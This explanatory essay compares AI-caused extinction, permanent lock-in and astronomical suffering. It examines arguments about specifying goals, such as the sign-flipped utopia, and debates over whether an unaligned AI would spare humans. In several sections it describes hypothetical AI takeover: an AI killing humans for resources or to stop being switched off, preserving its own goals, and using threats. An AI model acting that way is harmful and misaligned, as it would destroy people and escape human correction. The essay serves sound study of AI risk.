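# Astronomical suffering and extinction: which is harder to bring about, and which is likelier

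## The three outcomes and what it means to specify one

Philosophers and AI researchers who think about the long-term future worry about three kinds of catastrophe. Humanity might die out. It might survive under conditions that nobody can later change, such as a permanent dictatorship. Or the future might contain far more suffering than there has ever been, in humans, animals or digital minds. Much of the writing concerns advanced AI, since a sufficiently capable AI could cause any of these outcomes, deliberately or as a side effect. Researchers disagree about how much an agent would have to know about human values to cause each outcome on purpose, and about which outcome is most likely.

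### Extinction and lock-in

Extinction means the death of all humans, whatever exists afterwards. Some philosophers prefer a different notion. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She adds "premature" because humanity will eventually end anyway for physical reasons, and she doesn't specify humans because successors with comparable intelligence and capacity for welfare might carry on. On her wording, if thriving machine minds replaced humanity, that need not count as a catastrophe. The narrower meaning, the death of all humans, is the useful one for asking what it takes to kill everyone.

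Lock-in is a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, that has become practically impossible to change. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live very badly. She also notes that someone who lived through the takeover could not be certain it was permanent, because there would always be some chance that the dictatorship would collapse.

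AI matters here because it might remove the usual reasons why regimes end. DiGiovanni describes the mechanism in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. An agent with a final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) judges every plan by its current goals, including plans to change those goals. It will therefore tend to make sure that its later versions and successors pursue the same thing. If it also defeats its rivals and prevents human interference, its goals could shape the world for as long as it lasts. How long that might be is uncertain. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky defends the idea that AI could lead to societies stable for billions of years, but he counts it among the weakest parts of his argument and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

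### What counts as an s-risk

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, require severe suffering far exceeding everything Earth has seen so far. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sets the threshold at several orders of magnitude more than current suffering. He therefore excludes factory farming, although DiGiovanni estimates that about 70 billion land animals a year were being killed for meat by 2020.

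A second kind of definition has no fixed threshold. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) refers to suffering that is significant relative to the future suffering one expects and could do something about. Suppose forecasters expect humans to settle many galaxies, with a great deal of preventable suffering as a result. An event that caused a thousand times the suffering of Earth's whole history would meet the first definition, but it might not meet the second because it could be tiny relative to the preventable suffering already expected.

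Writers also differ on how badly off each victim must be. In the introductory talk *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) describes the severity as roughly that of factory farming. Sotala and Gloor place the worst cases one step beyond death and give extended torture as an example. Many more futures meet the lower standard, so two people who give different probabilities for "an s-risk" may be estimating different events.

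Sotala and Gloor also distinguish three outcomes by how suffering compares with everything else in the world. They score a mostly happy life as +1, a life that never begins as 0, and a mostly unhappy life as −1.

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this fraction outweighs all of Earth's past suffering.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time.
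- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, they outnumber happy ones across everyone who will ever live.

On this scoring, only the last of these means it would have been better if nobody had existed. An s-risk can therefore occur in a future that is good on balance. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. The unhappy would be only about one in ten billion, but that is still an enormous number, as many minds as a single star could support according to an estimate Sotala and Gloor cite.

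### How s-risks relate to existential risks

Most of these authors start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers any risk that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction falls under the first part and a bad lock-in under the second. S-risks are harder to classify. Daniel introduces them as a subclass of existential risks, the worst in both scope and severity, but allows exceptions. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, someone might hold that intelligent life had reached its potential, but only if they believed that the happiness outweighed the suffering. Daniel's organisation, the Foundational Research Institute, was committed to moral views that give special weight to suffering. It later became the Center on Long-Term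 Risk, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from it.

There is also no agreed ranking of the outcomes by badness. Greaves observes that views which give very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to imply that premature extinction would be bad at all. On such a view, extinction may even be good, while an s-risk is bad. These disagreements about badness are not directly relevant to how hard each outcome is to produce.

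A single future can also contain both extinction and an s-risk, since an AI might kill every human and then create suffering minds for its own purposes. Daniel illustrates this with the paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a powerful AI whose goal, making as many paperclips as possible, has nothing to do with humans. It might run simulations of sentient beings to learn something useful about paperclip production, or to estimate its chance of meeting aliens who would disrupt production.

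A locked-in regime may or may not be an s-risk. A world dictatorship that was confined to Earth and kept ten billion people poor and frightened might, at any one moment, add too little to present suffering to reach Baumann's threshold. If it lasted a hundred million years, the total could still far exceed all the suffering in Earth's past, which is the comparison Sotala and Gloor make. Someone who reserves the term for torture-like conditions would still not call it an s-risk. The same dictatorship would qualify on nearly any definition if it controlled other star systems and had a workforce of suffering digital minds. An s-risk can also occur without extinction or tyranny. A free and prosperous civilisation might spread wildlife to other planets, and with it hunger, disease and predation.

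### Incidental, agential and natural suffering

Baumann's typology, which DiGiovanni also follows, sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about.

*Incidental* suffering is a by-product of some other aim. The agent responsible is indifferent to it, or would prefer to avoid it but puts the other aim first. Factory farming is too small to be an s-risk itself but has this structure, since the cheapest way to supply meat happens to make animals miserable. Baumann suggests that future technology could also cause incidental suffering. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so he thinks learning machines might also work better with negative signals, and sufficiently complex machines might be able to suffer. Scientific simulations and games could also contain sentient creatures.

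*Agential* suffering is suffering that an agent causes on purpose, as an end or as a means. Baumann's examples include sadism, hatred of another group and the wish to punish wrongdoers. He also includes threats, since a party to an escalating conflict might commit to causing the worst outcome it can unless the other side yields.

*Natural* suffering occurs without any powerful agent. If many planets hold animals that live as wild animals do on Earth, the total suffering could be astronomical. Baumann worries least about this kind, because astronomers have seen no sign of alien life and he knows of no reason to expect a new natural source. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, he would class the resulting suffering as incidental.

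He presents these scenarios as informed guesses and warns against assuming that a vivid example is representative. The kinds are also sometimes hard to distinguish. Pain that steers a worker program and pain that backs up a threat are both means to an end, yet the first is incidental and the second agential. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the agent would do if it could get the same practical result without the suffering. The builder of worker programs would lose nothing by using a painless design that worked equally well. An agent that threatens someone compassionate needs the prospect of suffering, because a harmless substitute would give the victim no reason to give in.

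Incidental suffering is limited by the purpose it accompanies, and nobody has tried to make it intense, but neither limit applies to suffering that an agent optimises for. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that if civilisations devote some resources to matter arranged to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy, that matter could dominate any total of happiness and suffering. Shulman concludes that if extreme pleasure and extreme suffering are equally achievable, even a weak tendency towards kindness would tip the sum towards happiness. Sotala and Gloor reply that someone might build optimised suffering for extortion. Either way, a small amount of deliberate suffering could outweigh a great deal of incidental suffering, so the most likely source of suffering need not be the source of most of it.

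### Goals as functions over outcomes

Writers on AI usually analyse how hard an outcome is to specify by treating a goal as a function that assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. A paperclip maximiser's function, for example, returns the number of paperclips. Saying that an AI "wants" something means that such a function guides its choices, and implies nothing about feelings. Real systems may not have goals this tidy, but the idealisation makes the disagreements easier to state.

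Let V be a function that ranks outcomes exactly as human values would. It is doubtful that humans share one consistent ranking, but we assume for the sake of argument that they do. Then -V ranks the same outcomes in reverse. A third function, S, measures the amount of suffering, and an agent with S as its final goal is a suffering maximiser. The goals -V and S differ because an agent that pursued -V would seek whatever is worst by human standards, which might include humiliation, betrayal or the ruin of things people love, while a suffering maximiser would care about these only as sources of suffering.

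The description length of a goal V, written L(V), is the number of bits in its shortest complete description. In algorithmic information theory this is called Kolmogorov complexity. Adding an instruction to reverse the sign turns a description of V into a description of -V, so L(-V) is at most L(V) + c, where c is the small length of that instruction. The same instruction turns -V back into V, so the two lengths differ by at most c, however long the description of V is. This argument does not apply to S, whose description length depends on how much one must say to define suffering.

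Description length also depends on what the reader already knows. "Cook it the way our grandmother did" is a complete recipe for a sibling but useless to a stranger. Similarly, if an AI has learned a good model of human values from its training, a description can point to that model, and V, -V and perhaps S all become short. But a goal with a short description can still be hard to instill, because specifying an outcome means both giving an AI a goal that picks out that outcome and making the AI pursue it. The number of bits measures only the first part.

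### Outcomes that no one specifies

Many goals would lead to a catastrophe even though the goals themselves don't mention one. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. Almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more energy and matter. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls space colonisation an attractive subgoal for almost any powerful optimisation process because it gives control over the most resources. A paperclip maximiser could also have reason to remove humans, who use resources and might try to switch it off, although its goal doesn't refer to them. The same reasoning applies to incidental suffering, since an agent indifferent to suffering would accept any amount of it for a slight gain in efficiency. The thesis is weaker for modest goals, because an AI that wants only one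 paperclip, and is content to be fairly sure of having it, gains little from more resources.

Value fragility, a claim associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that a small error in specifying human values would lose most of what makes a future good. It does not by itself imply that the resulting future would contain suffering. DiGiovanni notes that most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so most failures to give an AI human values would leave it without a goal of increasing suffering.

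The last distinction is between knowing human values and caring about them. A con artist may understand exactly what his victim values and use that knowledge to rob her. Similarly, an agent may have an accurate model of V while a different function guides its choices. Three agents could share that model while one pursues V, another -V and the third paperclips. The third could still use the model to predict, persuade or threaten people. Evidence that an AI understands human values is therefore not enough to establish what it will do with them, so for each outcome we have to examine separately what the AI must know and what it must pursue.

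| Outcome | What must the agent know? | What must it want? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Anything about human values, or only what keeps people alive? | The death of humans, or any goal that competes with them for resources? |
| Bad lock-in | How much about people, in order to keep control of them indefinitely? | A bad regime as such, or only that its own rule or present values should last? |
| Incidental suffering | That the things it builds or uses can suffer? | Anything in particular, or is indifference enough? |
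| Suffering as a threat | How exactly must it know what its target cares about? | Only the concession, or also to carry out the threat if the target refuses? |
| Suffering as a goal | All of V, or only a working definition of suffering? | Suffering for its own sake; how could an agent come to have that goal? |

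## The view that a hell is as hard to specify as a utopia

Some people who expect AI to kill everyone take one comfort in the difficulty of aligning it (making it pursue the goals its builders intend), because they think the same difficulty rules out almost every fate worse than death. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a late 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument briefly and clearly.

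Its author describes alignment as encoding human preferences into an AI "bit by bit". The author thinks current training methods encode almost none, so developers are in effect drawing an AI's preferences at random. Better tools would let them encode more bits, and perfect tools for reading and editing the AI's parameters would let them encode as many as they liked. "Build us our perfect world" would take many thousands of bits, and "Build us a hell" would take about as many, because it is the same request with the sign flipped.

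The author concludes that anyone who could build a hell-making AI could almost certainly build a utopia-making one instead. People who can't build the utopia are probably too far from it to build the hell either, and they will get an AI with arbitrary goals, which kills everyone. Making a suffering maximiser by accident would require tools within a very narrow range of strength. The author is reassured only about technical ability, and still worries a good deal about what people would do with an AI that obeyed them.

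The strength of the tools is the number of bits builders can get into the function that guides the AI's choices, not how much the AI knows about human values.

### A worked example

Suppose a complete description of V takes n = 10,000 bits. In a simple code, 9,999 of them describe the ranking of outcomes, and the last determines whether the AI pursues the top of the ranking or the bottom. The descriptions of V and -V then have the same length and differ in one bit. Suppose also that every string of 10,000 bits describes some goal, that the tools let builders set any k bits they choose, and that coin tosses determine the rest.

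| Bits the tools encode (k) | Builders who want V | Builders who want -V |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (far below n) | get V with probability 2^-9,900 | get -V with probability 2^-9,900 |
| 9,995 (just below n) | get V with probability 1/32 | get -V with probability 1/32 |
| 10,000 or more | get V | get -V |

In the top row, all 9,900 coins must land the right way, and the chance of that is roughly one in 10^2,980. In the middle row, five coins remain, and one of their 32 possible results is correct. The columns match because the code treats the two goals alike.

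Builders who want V get -V by accident only if they leave the sign bit to chance, it comes out wrong, and every other missing bit comes out right. If they have set k of the n = 10,000 bits, the probability of this is 2^-(n-k), which is above 1% only when six or fewer bits are missing, the narrow range the essay refers to. Builders who set the sign bit first would never get -V in this model, although a real system might corrupt a bit they had set correctly.

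The code is artificial, but the near-equality doesn't depend on it. If c, the length of the sign-reversing instruction, is 20 bits and the shortest description of V takes 10,000 bits, then the shortest description of -V takes between 9,980 and 10,020. If it takes 9,985, tools that can encode at most 9,990 bits could specify the hell but not the utopia. So whoever can specify one can specify the other, unless their limit falls between the two lengths, which differ by at most 20 bits.

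### What the count leaves out

The result covers -V but not S, the goal of a suffering maximiser, yet the essay moves from a "hell" to a "suffering-maximizer" as though they needed the same description. If S took only 500 bits and a utopia took 10,000, anyone whose tools could encode between 500 and 9,999 bits could specify a suffering maximiser but not a utopia. That range would cover most of the scale instead of a narrow part of it. The equal-bits argument doesn't establish how long S is.

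The essay itself describes a future of vast suffering that nobody specifies. Its author considers a plan to build an AI that can safely perform one limited task, use it to halt dangerous AI research everywhere, and wait until humanity is wise enough to choose its future. The author doubts that such an AI is possible, since even "create a strawberry" includes unstated conditions such as not murdering anyone for it. If it were possible, the author would still expect drone swarms to crush every rebellion and trillions of simulated humans to be exploited for cheap labour, and puts the probability of a permanent dystopia in that case above 90%. The essay gives little support for that number. Still, the exploitation of trillions of minds could easily amount to an s-risk, even though nobody in this scenario has encoded -V.

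The argument also makes an assumption about where k is likely to fall. If k could be anything from zero to far above n, it would be surprising to find it in the last few bits before n. But developers are trying to reach n and may deploy a system when they believe they have, and people's errors tend to cluster around what they are aiming at. We also can't tell by counting bits what the other 31 goals in the middle row would do. On the strict reading of value fragility, nearly all of them are as worthless as paperclips, but people who fear nearly aligned AI think some are much worse.

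One reader of the essay objected that the argument fails if we get "alignment by default", in which ordinary training on human data happens to produce an AI with roughly human values. The essay relies on the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and infers that a method for pointing an AI at universal flourishing could point it at anything else. The reader replied that systems trained on human data might not be so flexible. In the example's terms, V would then take almost no effort to achieve, while -V would remain difficult. The author agreed that the essay should have mentioned this possibility, but noted that the post that introduced the idea gave it a probability of about 10% at best.

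The author made a larger concession when repeating the argument in reply to *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a post urging people to give s-risks more attention. The author said the argument assumes that anything short of success at alignment is fatal. Many researchers don't accept that assumption. Shard theory, for example, is the hypothesis that training gives an AI a collection of context-dependent motivations rather than a single goal, and the author understands its supporters to believe that rough alignment would be enough to prevent extinction. The author thought people who believe this should give hell a non-negligible probability, and was puzzled that they didn't seem worried.

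In the example, an AI with k = 5,000 has half the bits of V. On the strict model, it is as deadly as an AI with none, so no one survives to suffer. On the forgiving model, it might keep people alive because it cares about some of what they care about, but the missing half might include their freedom or their relief from pain. The equal-bits argument is therefore much more reassuring to someone who is very pessimistic about extinction than to someone who is moderately optimistic.

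### The smaller target

Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a hyperexistential catastrophe as any outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills us. To cause something worse, the AI would have to aim for, or at least identify, particular outcomes of very low value, which makes such a catastrophe "a much smaller target". He adds that it at least seems this way, "and we sure hope so". He derives a design principle from this claim: because the target is small, builders can feasibly keep early AI systems well away from it.

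This claim covers a whole class of bad outcomes, so it doesn't depend on anyone encoding -V exactly. It is also less precise, because there is no agreed way of counting goals. The share of goals that lead to an outcome equals the probability of that outcome only if the goal is chosen more or less at random. If some agent had a reason to aim at human suffering, for revenge or as a threat, the rarity of such goals would provide little protection.

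Yudkowsky's reason also applies to fewer cases than his definition. The paperclip maximiser that runs simulations of sentient beings does not seek outcomes of low value, but the result could still be worse than a universe of paperclips, and so hyperexistential by his definition.

*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* starts from a similar picture but draws a different practical conclusion. It argues that alignment aims at a tiny patch in the space of possible values, whereas preventing s-risks only requires avoiding some outliers. It compares this to a shooting range, where it is much easier to avoid killing the people next to you than to hit the centre of the target. It therefore argues that work on s-risks is more tractable than work on alignment and should come first. One can agree with Yudkowsky that hell is a small target without agreeing that preventing it deserves less effort.

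### Why extinction would be the default

The view also holds that extinction requires no model of human values. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers there have held similar opinions for years, and MIRI's *The Problem* gives the current view of its research scientists that developing smarter-than-human AI this decade would result in "an unprecedented catastrophe".

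In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the most likely result of a rush to build such AI is that it consumes the Earth for resources to pursue some goal, wiping out humanity in the process. They do not claim complete certainty, and they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him. *Resources for Chapter 5*, another supplement, bases the argument on two points: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI would have no lasting use for them, and it is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

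Soares had set out the steps in an earlier forum post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, which considers an AI that is truly indifferent to humans and can achieve more of its goal with more resources. Plants, animals and people contain energy the AI could use. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That energy could give the AI a slightly faster start, which would let its probes reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

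Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take the energy in the Earth's living things even though the rest of the solar system holds far more, provided that extracting it yielded more energy than it used. The AI could also kill everyone indirectly, because enclosing the sun to capture its output would freeze the Earth.

His second reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real competitor to the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Their ability to work and trade would not protect them, since a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and most of those that remain are kept because some people like horses.

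If this is right, the AI needs hardly any knowledge of human beings. It needs none to compete with them for sunlight. It must know what they can do and what would kill them to remove them as a threat, but not what they value. In the example above, extinction is the expected result at k = 100 and would still be at k = 0.

The essay on LessWrong goes further and assumes that an AI with random preferences would kill everyone "quickly and painlessly", but an AI's indifference doesn't guarantee that death would be quick or painless. People could starve, for example, because the AI had taken over the farmland. The phrase "merely death" leaves out such suffering, which would be terrible, though it would end with the last human and so fall far short of an s-risk.

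### Whether an AI would spare anyone

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares that the argument leaves out the size of the numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. Keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year, and even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself against human interference with far less than a trillionth of its resources. Even a minute preference for human survival would outweigh such small gains. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would happily spend more than that on preserving the environment or treating fictional characters well.

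Christiano also mentions trade. Humans in a future where alignment succeeded might reward AIs that had spared people elsewhere, and aliens who cared about weaker species might do the same. Some of these deals would involve parties who never meet but cooperate because each can predict how the other reasons. Soares finds part of this reasoning confused, but he thinks it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

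Christiano put the probability that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at roughly 50%, for reasons that have little to do with the energy in the biosphere. AIs at war with each other might need to seize resources quickly. A weak AI might find it easier to kill people than to control them, or might carry out threats to make them back down. An AI might also dislike humans, or want the Earth in particular for a data centre. He considered each of these more likely than death through indifference alone.

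Soares answered that his post was about an AI that is *utterly* indifferent, and that whether real AIs would be indifferent was a separate question. He also expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage too quickly for long resource wars. There is little disagreement about the conditional claim. Ryan Greenblatt, who believes that many people would probably survive, accepts in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that everyone would die if AIs held all the power and had no motive to keep humans alive. He and Soares disagree about how likely AIs are to lack even a slight motive to do so.

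In notes written after the book appeared, which he describes as low-effort, Greenblatt tries to put numbers on this. He thinks it about 85% likely that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, from their own preferences or from trade. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at around 20%. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, several AIs might be locked in an industrial race that none could slow without losing, or an AI might never get round to such a low priority, as often happens in human organisations. The chance that a small motive exists and suffices is therefore about 70%. Allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates that industrial expansion would cause extinction in 15% of takeovers. The fighting itself and AIs that actively want people dead add most of the rest,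 for a total of about 25%. He expects about half of all living people to die in a takeover.

These figures express a judgement, and no measurement supports the 85% on which most of the result depends. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt had put the chance of extinction given a takeover at one in three, which he later revised downwards. One reader of the 2025 notes accepted the structure of the argument but gave only a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little, because alignment good enough to produce real concern for humans would, in this reader's view, probably have prevented the takeover.

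An AI's preference has a weight (how much the AI will give up for it) and a content (what it is a preference for). Christiano's figures show that a tiny weight would be enough, but not that the content takes few bits to specify. An AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on the wrong description of a human being would save nobody. Soares believes that making an AI care about us a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

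Christiano answered in a related exchange that the AI only has to give some weight to what existing weaker creatures want, which they can tell it, and doesn't need a copy of human values. This takes a much shorter description than V because it points to people instead of listing what matters to them. He added that humans show some concern of this kind for animals even though evolution wasn't aimed at producing it. Soares replied that there are many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of the weak, most of which would ruin them. For example, an AI might grant wishes literally to people too unwise to use them. He nevertheless said that the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting a random unaligned AI to keep people around and warp them instead of killing them. This concession is significant for comparing extinction with suffering, since it makes human survival more likely without improving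 the lives people would have.

### How survivors would live

The ways of sparing people that use the fewest resources are not very attractive. According to Redwood Research's notes, preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the resources within an AI's reach. Keeping human bodies alive in a shelter while the oceans boil would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take about a trillionth. Greenblatt counts people as alive if they agree to be scanned, or would agree on reflection, and as dead if an AI alters them beyond recognition against their will. His 25% therefore isn't quite the probability that the last biological human dies.

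*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if a superintelligence decides to keep humanity at all, it has no reason to do so badly. Its real constraints are matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe, and it could make human lives as good as possible within whatever share of the universe it allots them. Even a small share could be a great deal for eight billion people. On this view, the survivors have lost control of the future but may otherwise be well off. Yudkowsky and Soares regard survival as a niche scenario and a poor consolation, and compare it to a friend drinking poison and living on paralysed from the neck down.

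How good these lives would be depends on why the AI had kept people alive. An AI that respected their wishes could leave them in peace. An AI whose training had left it attached to a distorted idea of a human might remake people to fit that idea. The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined crude simulated people who say "amazing work!!!" around the clock. Greenblatt also mentions that an AI might hold people hostage to threaten someone who cared about them, which he expects would be worse than death.

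Even the bad versions, such as a dictatorship confined to Earth, would usually be too small to count as s-risks unless they lasted extremely long. The dispute about survivors is therefore mostly about whether extinction or a bad lock-in is more likely.

The exception is an AI that wants more humans. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post suggested that AIs trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave existing people alone and would not want to create people if none existed. But an AI that wanted a certain kind of human-like creature to exist could fill galaxies with them, and whether they suffered would depend on details of that preference that nobody had intended.

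## The view that suffering is easier to specify than a good future

The equal-bits argument compares a utopia with its exact reverse. But a future could be terrible without being that reverse, and some people think this makes a terrible future easier to build than a utopia. They reason that a good future has to satisfy many human wishes, while pain alone is enough to make a future bad.

LessWrong users debated this in 2017 when they discussed Daniel's talk on s-risks. One user, cousin_it, said that large amounts of human value seem harder to achieve than large amounts of disvalue, because human value involves much more than pleasure, while disvalue requires only pain. The same user added that it is currently much easier to create a life filled with pain than one that fulfils human values.

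David Althaus, who had written about s-risks with Gloor the year before, similarly argued that a very good future is conjunctive, meaning that it must meet many conditions at once. People must be largely free of pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness and death. In his view, a bad future is disjunctive because it could result from any one of many failures, such as sadistic programmers, a botched attempt at AI safety or a totalitarian regime. He also remarked that even an untalented writer can invent a convincing dystopia, while hardly anyone can describe a true utopia in detail.

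Another participant argued that an agent trying to cause the most human suffering possible in a given amount of space and time would need a good model of human values, just as a benevolent agent would. An agent that merely wanted an astronomical amount of suffering would need to know much less about what people value, because it could fill space with people living in bad conditions and stop them from escaping.

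### Ten conditions for a good future

Suppose that a good future requires ten conditions, each of which holds independently with probability 0.9. The probability that all ten hold is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the future will probably fail at least one condition even though each is very likely to hold.

It is doubtful, though, that the ten conditions are independent. Althaus allowed that an AI with the right values would secure all of them at once, although he thought many things would have to go right to give it those values. If a single cause like this made the conditions all hold or all fail together, and each held with probability 0.9, the chance of a good future would also be 0.9. At the other extreme, if exactly one condition always failed and each was equally likely to be the one, each would still hold with probability 0.9, but the good future would never happen. The ten separate probabilities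 are therefore compatible with any chance of a good future from 0 to 0.9.

A common cause is more plausible than mutually exclusive failures, since a civilisation that can end disease and poverty is probably better able to deal with loneliness too. But a common cause also makes complete failure much more likely. Ten independent conditions would all fail together once in ten billion cases, compared with once in ten if their failures had a single common cause.

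A bigger problem for the argument is that failing one condition falls far short of an s-risk. In the independent case, exactly one condition fails with probability 0.39, and three or more fail with probability 0.07. If the only failure is boredom, the civilisation might be just and healthy but dull. An introductory essay from the research group Forethought proposes that if humanity survives this century, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones. That would be an enormous loss, but such a future could still contain little suffering.

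The present world fails many of the conditions for a good future at once. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* lists inequality, conflict, poverty, subjugation and the intense suffering of animals in human hands among the reasons the world falls far short of what modern wealth and technology would allow. It also notes that people in the past often failed to see that their social arrangements were wrong, even when they were the victims. So some conditions might fail without anyone noticing, and which ones fail matters as much as how many.

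Suppose only two of the ten conditions are dangerous, meaning that an s-risk follows if either fails. One might be that nobody builds industries that use suffering minds, and the other that no cruel regime controls many star systems. If all ten conditions are independent, the results are as follows.

| Chance that each condition holds | Good future (all ten hold) | S-risk (a dangerous one fails) | Something in between |
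|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 90% | 35% | 19% | 46% |
| 80% | 11% | 36% | 53% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 75% | 25% |

The good future and the s-risk are about equally likely when each condition holds with probability 0.87. Adding harmless conditions would make the good future less likely without making the s-risk more likely. Nobody has a list of which conditions are dangerous, and without knowing how many there are, one can't infer that hell is probable from the fact that utopia is improbable.

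Althaus and Gloor's 2016 article for the Center on Long-Term Risk avoids this gap by counting routes to an s-risk directly. Even if each scenario is improbable, the probability that at least one occurs may be fairly high. With ten independent scenarios that each have a 2% chance, that probability is about 18%. Althaus and Gloor cite psychological research by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter in which people judged "A or B" to be less likely than A alone, which is impossible, and warn that we may underestimate s-risks in the same way.

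Each scenario of astronomical suffering may require fewer conditions than a good future, but it still requires several. Someone must create a vast number of minds that can suffer, put them in a bad state, keep them in it for a long time and meet no effective resistance. If each of these four steps had a probability of 0.3 given the earlier ones, the scenario would have a probability of 0.8%. Lasting agony is also harder to produce than it sounds, because most ways of severely damaging a body kill it or make it unconscious.

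### Counting arrangements of matter

Althaus and Gloor add in a footnote that human ideas of what is valuable are complex, so the configurations of matter that people would value highly on reflection are "arguably" fewer than those that contain strong suffering or something else of great disvalue. They conclude that, other things being equal, a process is more likely to create the bad configurations incidentally.

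They illustrate this with Boltzmann brains, hypothetical brains that form when particles happen to come together in the right way. If one existed for a few seconds and felt intense happiness, many people wouldn't care much, because the experience isn't part of an actual life and doesn't satisfy any wish about the world. But they might care a lot if the brain spent those seconds in agony.

But the happy brain may be physically no rarer than the one in agony. The counts differ because people ask more of a good thing than of a bad one. A classical hedonist, who values any intense happiness whatever it is connected to, would add the happy brain to the first count and might find the two about equal. The footnote's claim is therefore partly ethical, and the hedonist could reject it without disputing any physical fact.

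Both classes are also extremely rare. Almost every arrangement of a planet's atoms is lifeless, so a random draw would practically never produce a utopia or a hell. How likely each one is depends on the processes that actually shape the future, which include agents who choose what to build. For example, most of a city's bricks are in walls because people wanted walls, even though nearly all the possible arrangements of those bricks are heaps.

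Althaus and Gloor take this into account. They think the future probably contains more happiness than suffering in expectation, and plausibly a good deal more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They reject only the very optimistic ratios, such as a million to one, that some effective altruists had given them. In their footnote on futures shaped by indifferent processes, they concede that many sources of incidental suffering could produce incidental happiness instead. But rather than choosing at random, even an indifferent agent picks the design that works best for its purpose, so counting the possible designs is little help in judging whether the chosen one can suffer.

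### The window between m and n bits

The earlier example put m, the description length of S, at 500 bits and n, the description length of V, at 10,000 bits. On those figures, developers whose tools improved gradually would be able to build a hell long before they could build a utopia.

A short description makes suffering easier to bring about for people who aim at it, but does almost nothing to make it likely by accident. If coin tosses set every bit, a particular goal of 500 bits would come up with probability 2^-500, or about 3 in 10^151. That is vastly more likely than a particular goal of 10,000 bits, though both are too unlikely to ever happen.

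If suffering is easy to specify, that also helps people who want to prevent it. If reversing the sign takes 20 bits, then "minimise suffering" takes at most 520. That would be a dangerous goal on its own, since an AI could fulfil it by painlessly killing everything that can suffer. But builders might use the description of S to restrict how an AI pursues some other goal. cousin_it similarly suggested that if we "just" solved the problem of consciousness and told an AI what suffering is, we might prevent the worst hells in one go, without specifying the rest of human values.

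That "just" is a reason to doubt that m is anywhere near 500. An AI that maximised suffering would need a criterion for it that applied to minds unlike any that now exist, and the single word "suffering" doesn't supply one. The criterion would have to settle whether a program suffers when it receives a negative training signal, or whether an insect suffers when it loses a leg. No accepted theory of consciousness answers such questions, and cousin_it called solving the problem a very tall order, though perhaps easier than settling all the philosophy behind a good future.

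A complete description of V would have to include answers to the same questions, because people care about which beings suffer. A short instruction should therefore be enough to extract S from that description, so m can't be much larger than n, though it could be nearly as large. If the theory of consciousness took up 9,000 of the 10,000 bits in V, the window would shrink to roughly the last tenth of the scale.

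Someone who wanted a great deal of suffering, but not necessarily the maximum, would not need the theory. We know that humans and many other animals can suffer, so it would be enough to copy them and treat them badly. This is the second task in the LessWrong exchange, and its description might be very short because it refers to existing creatures instead of explaining what makes them suffer.

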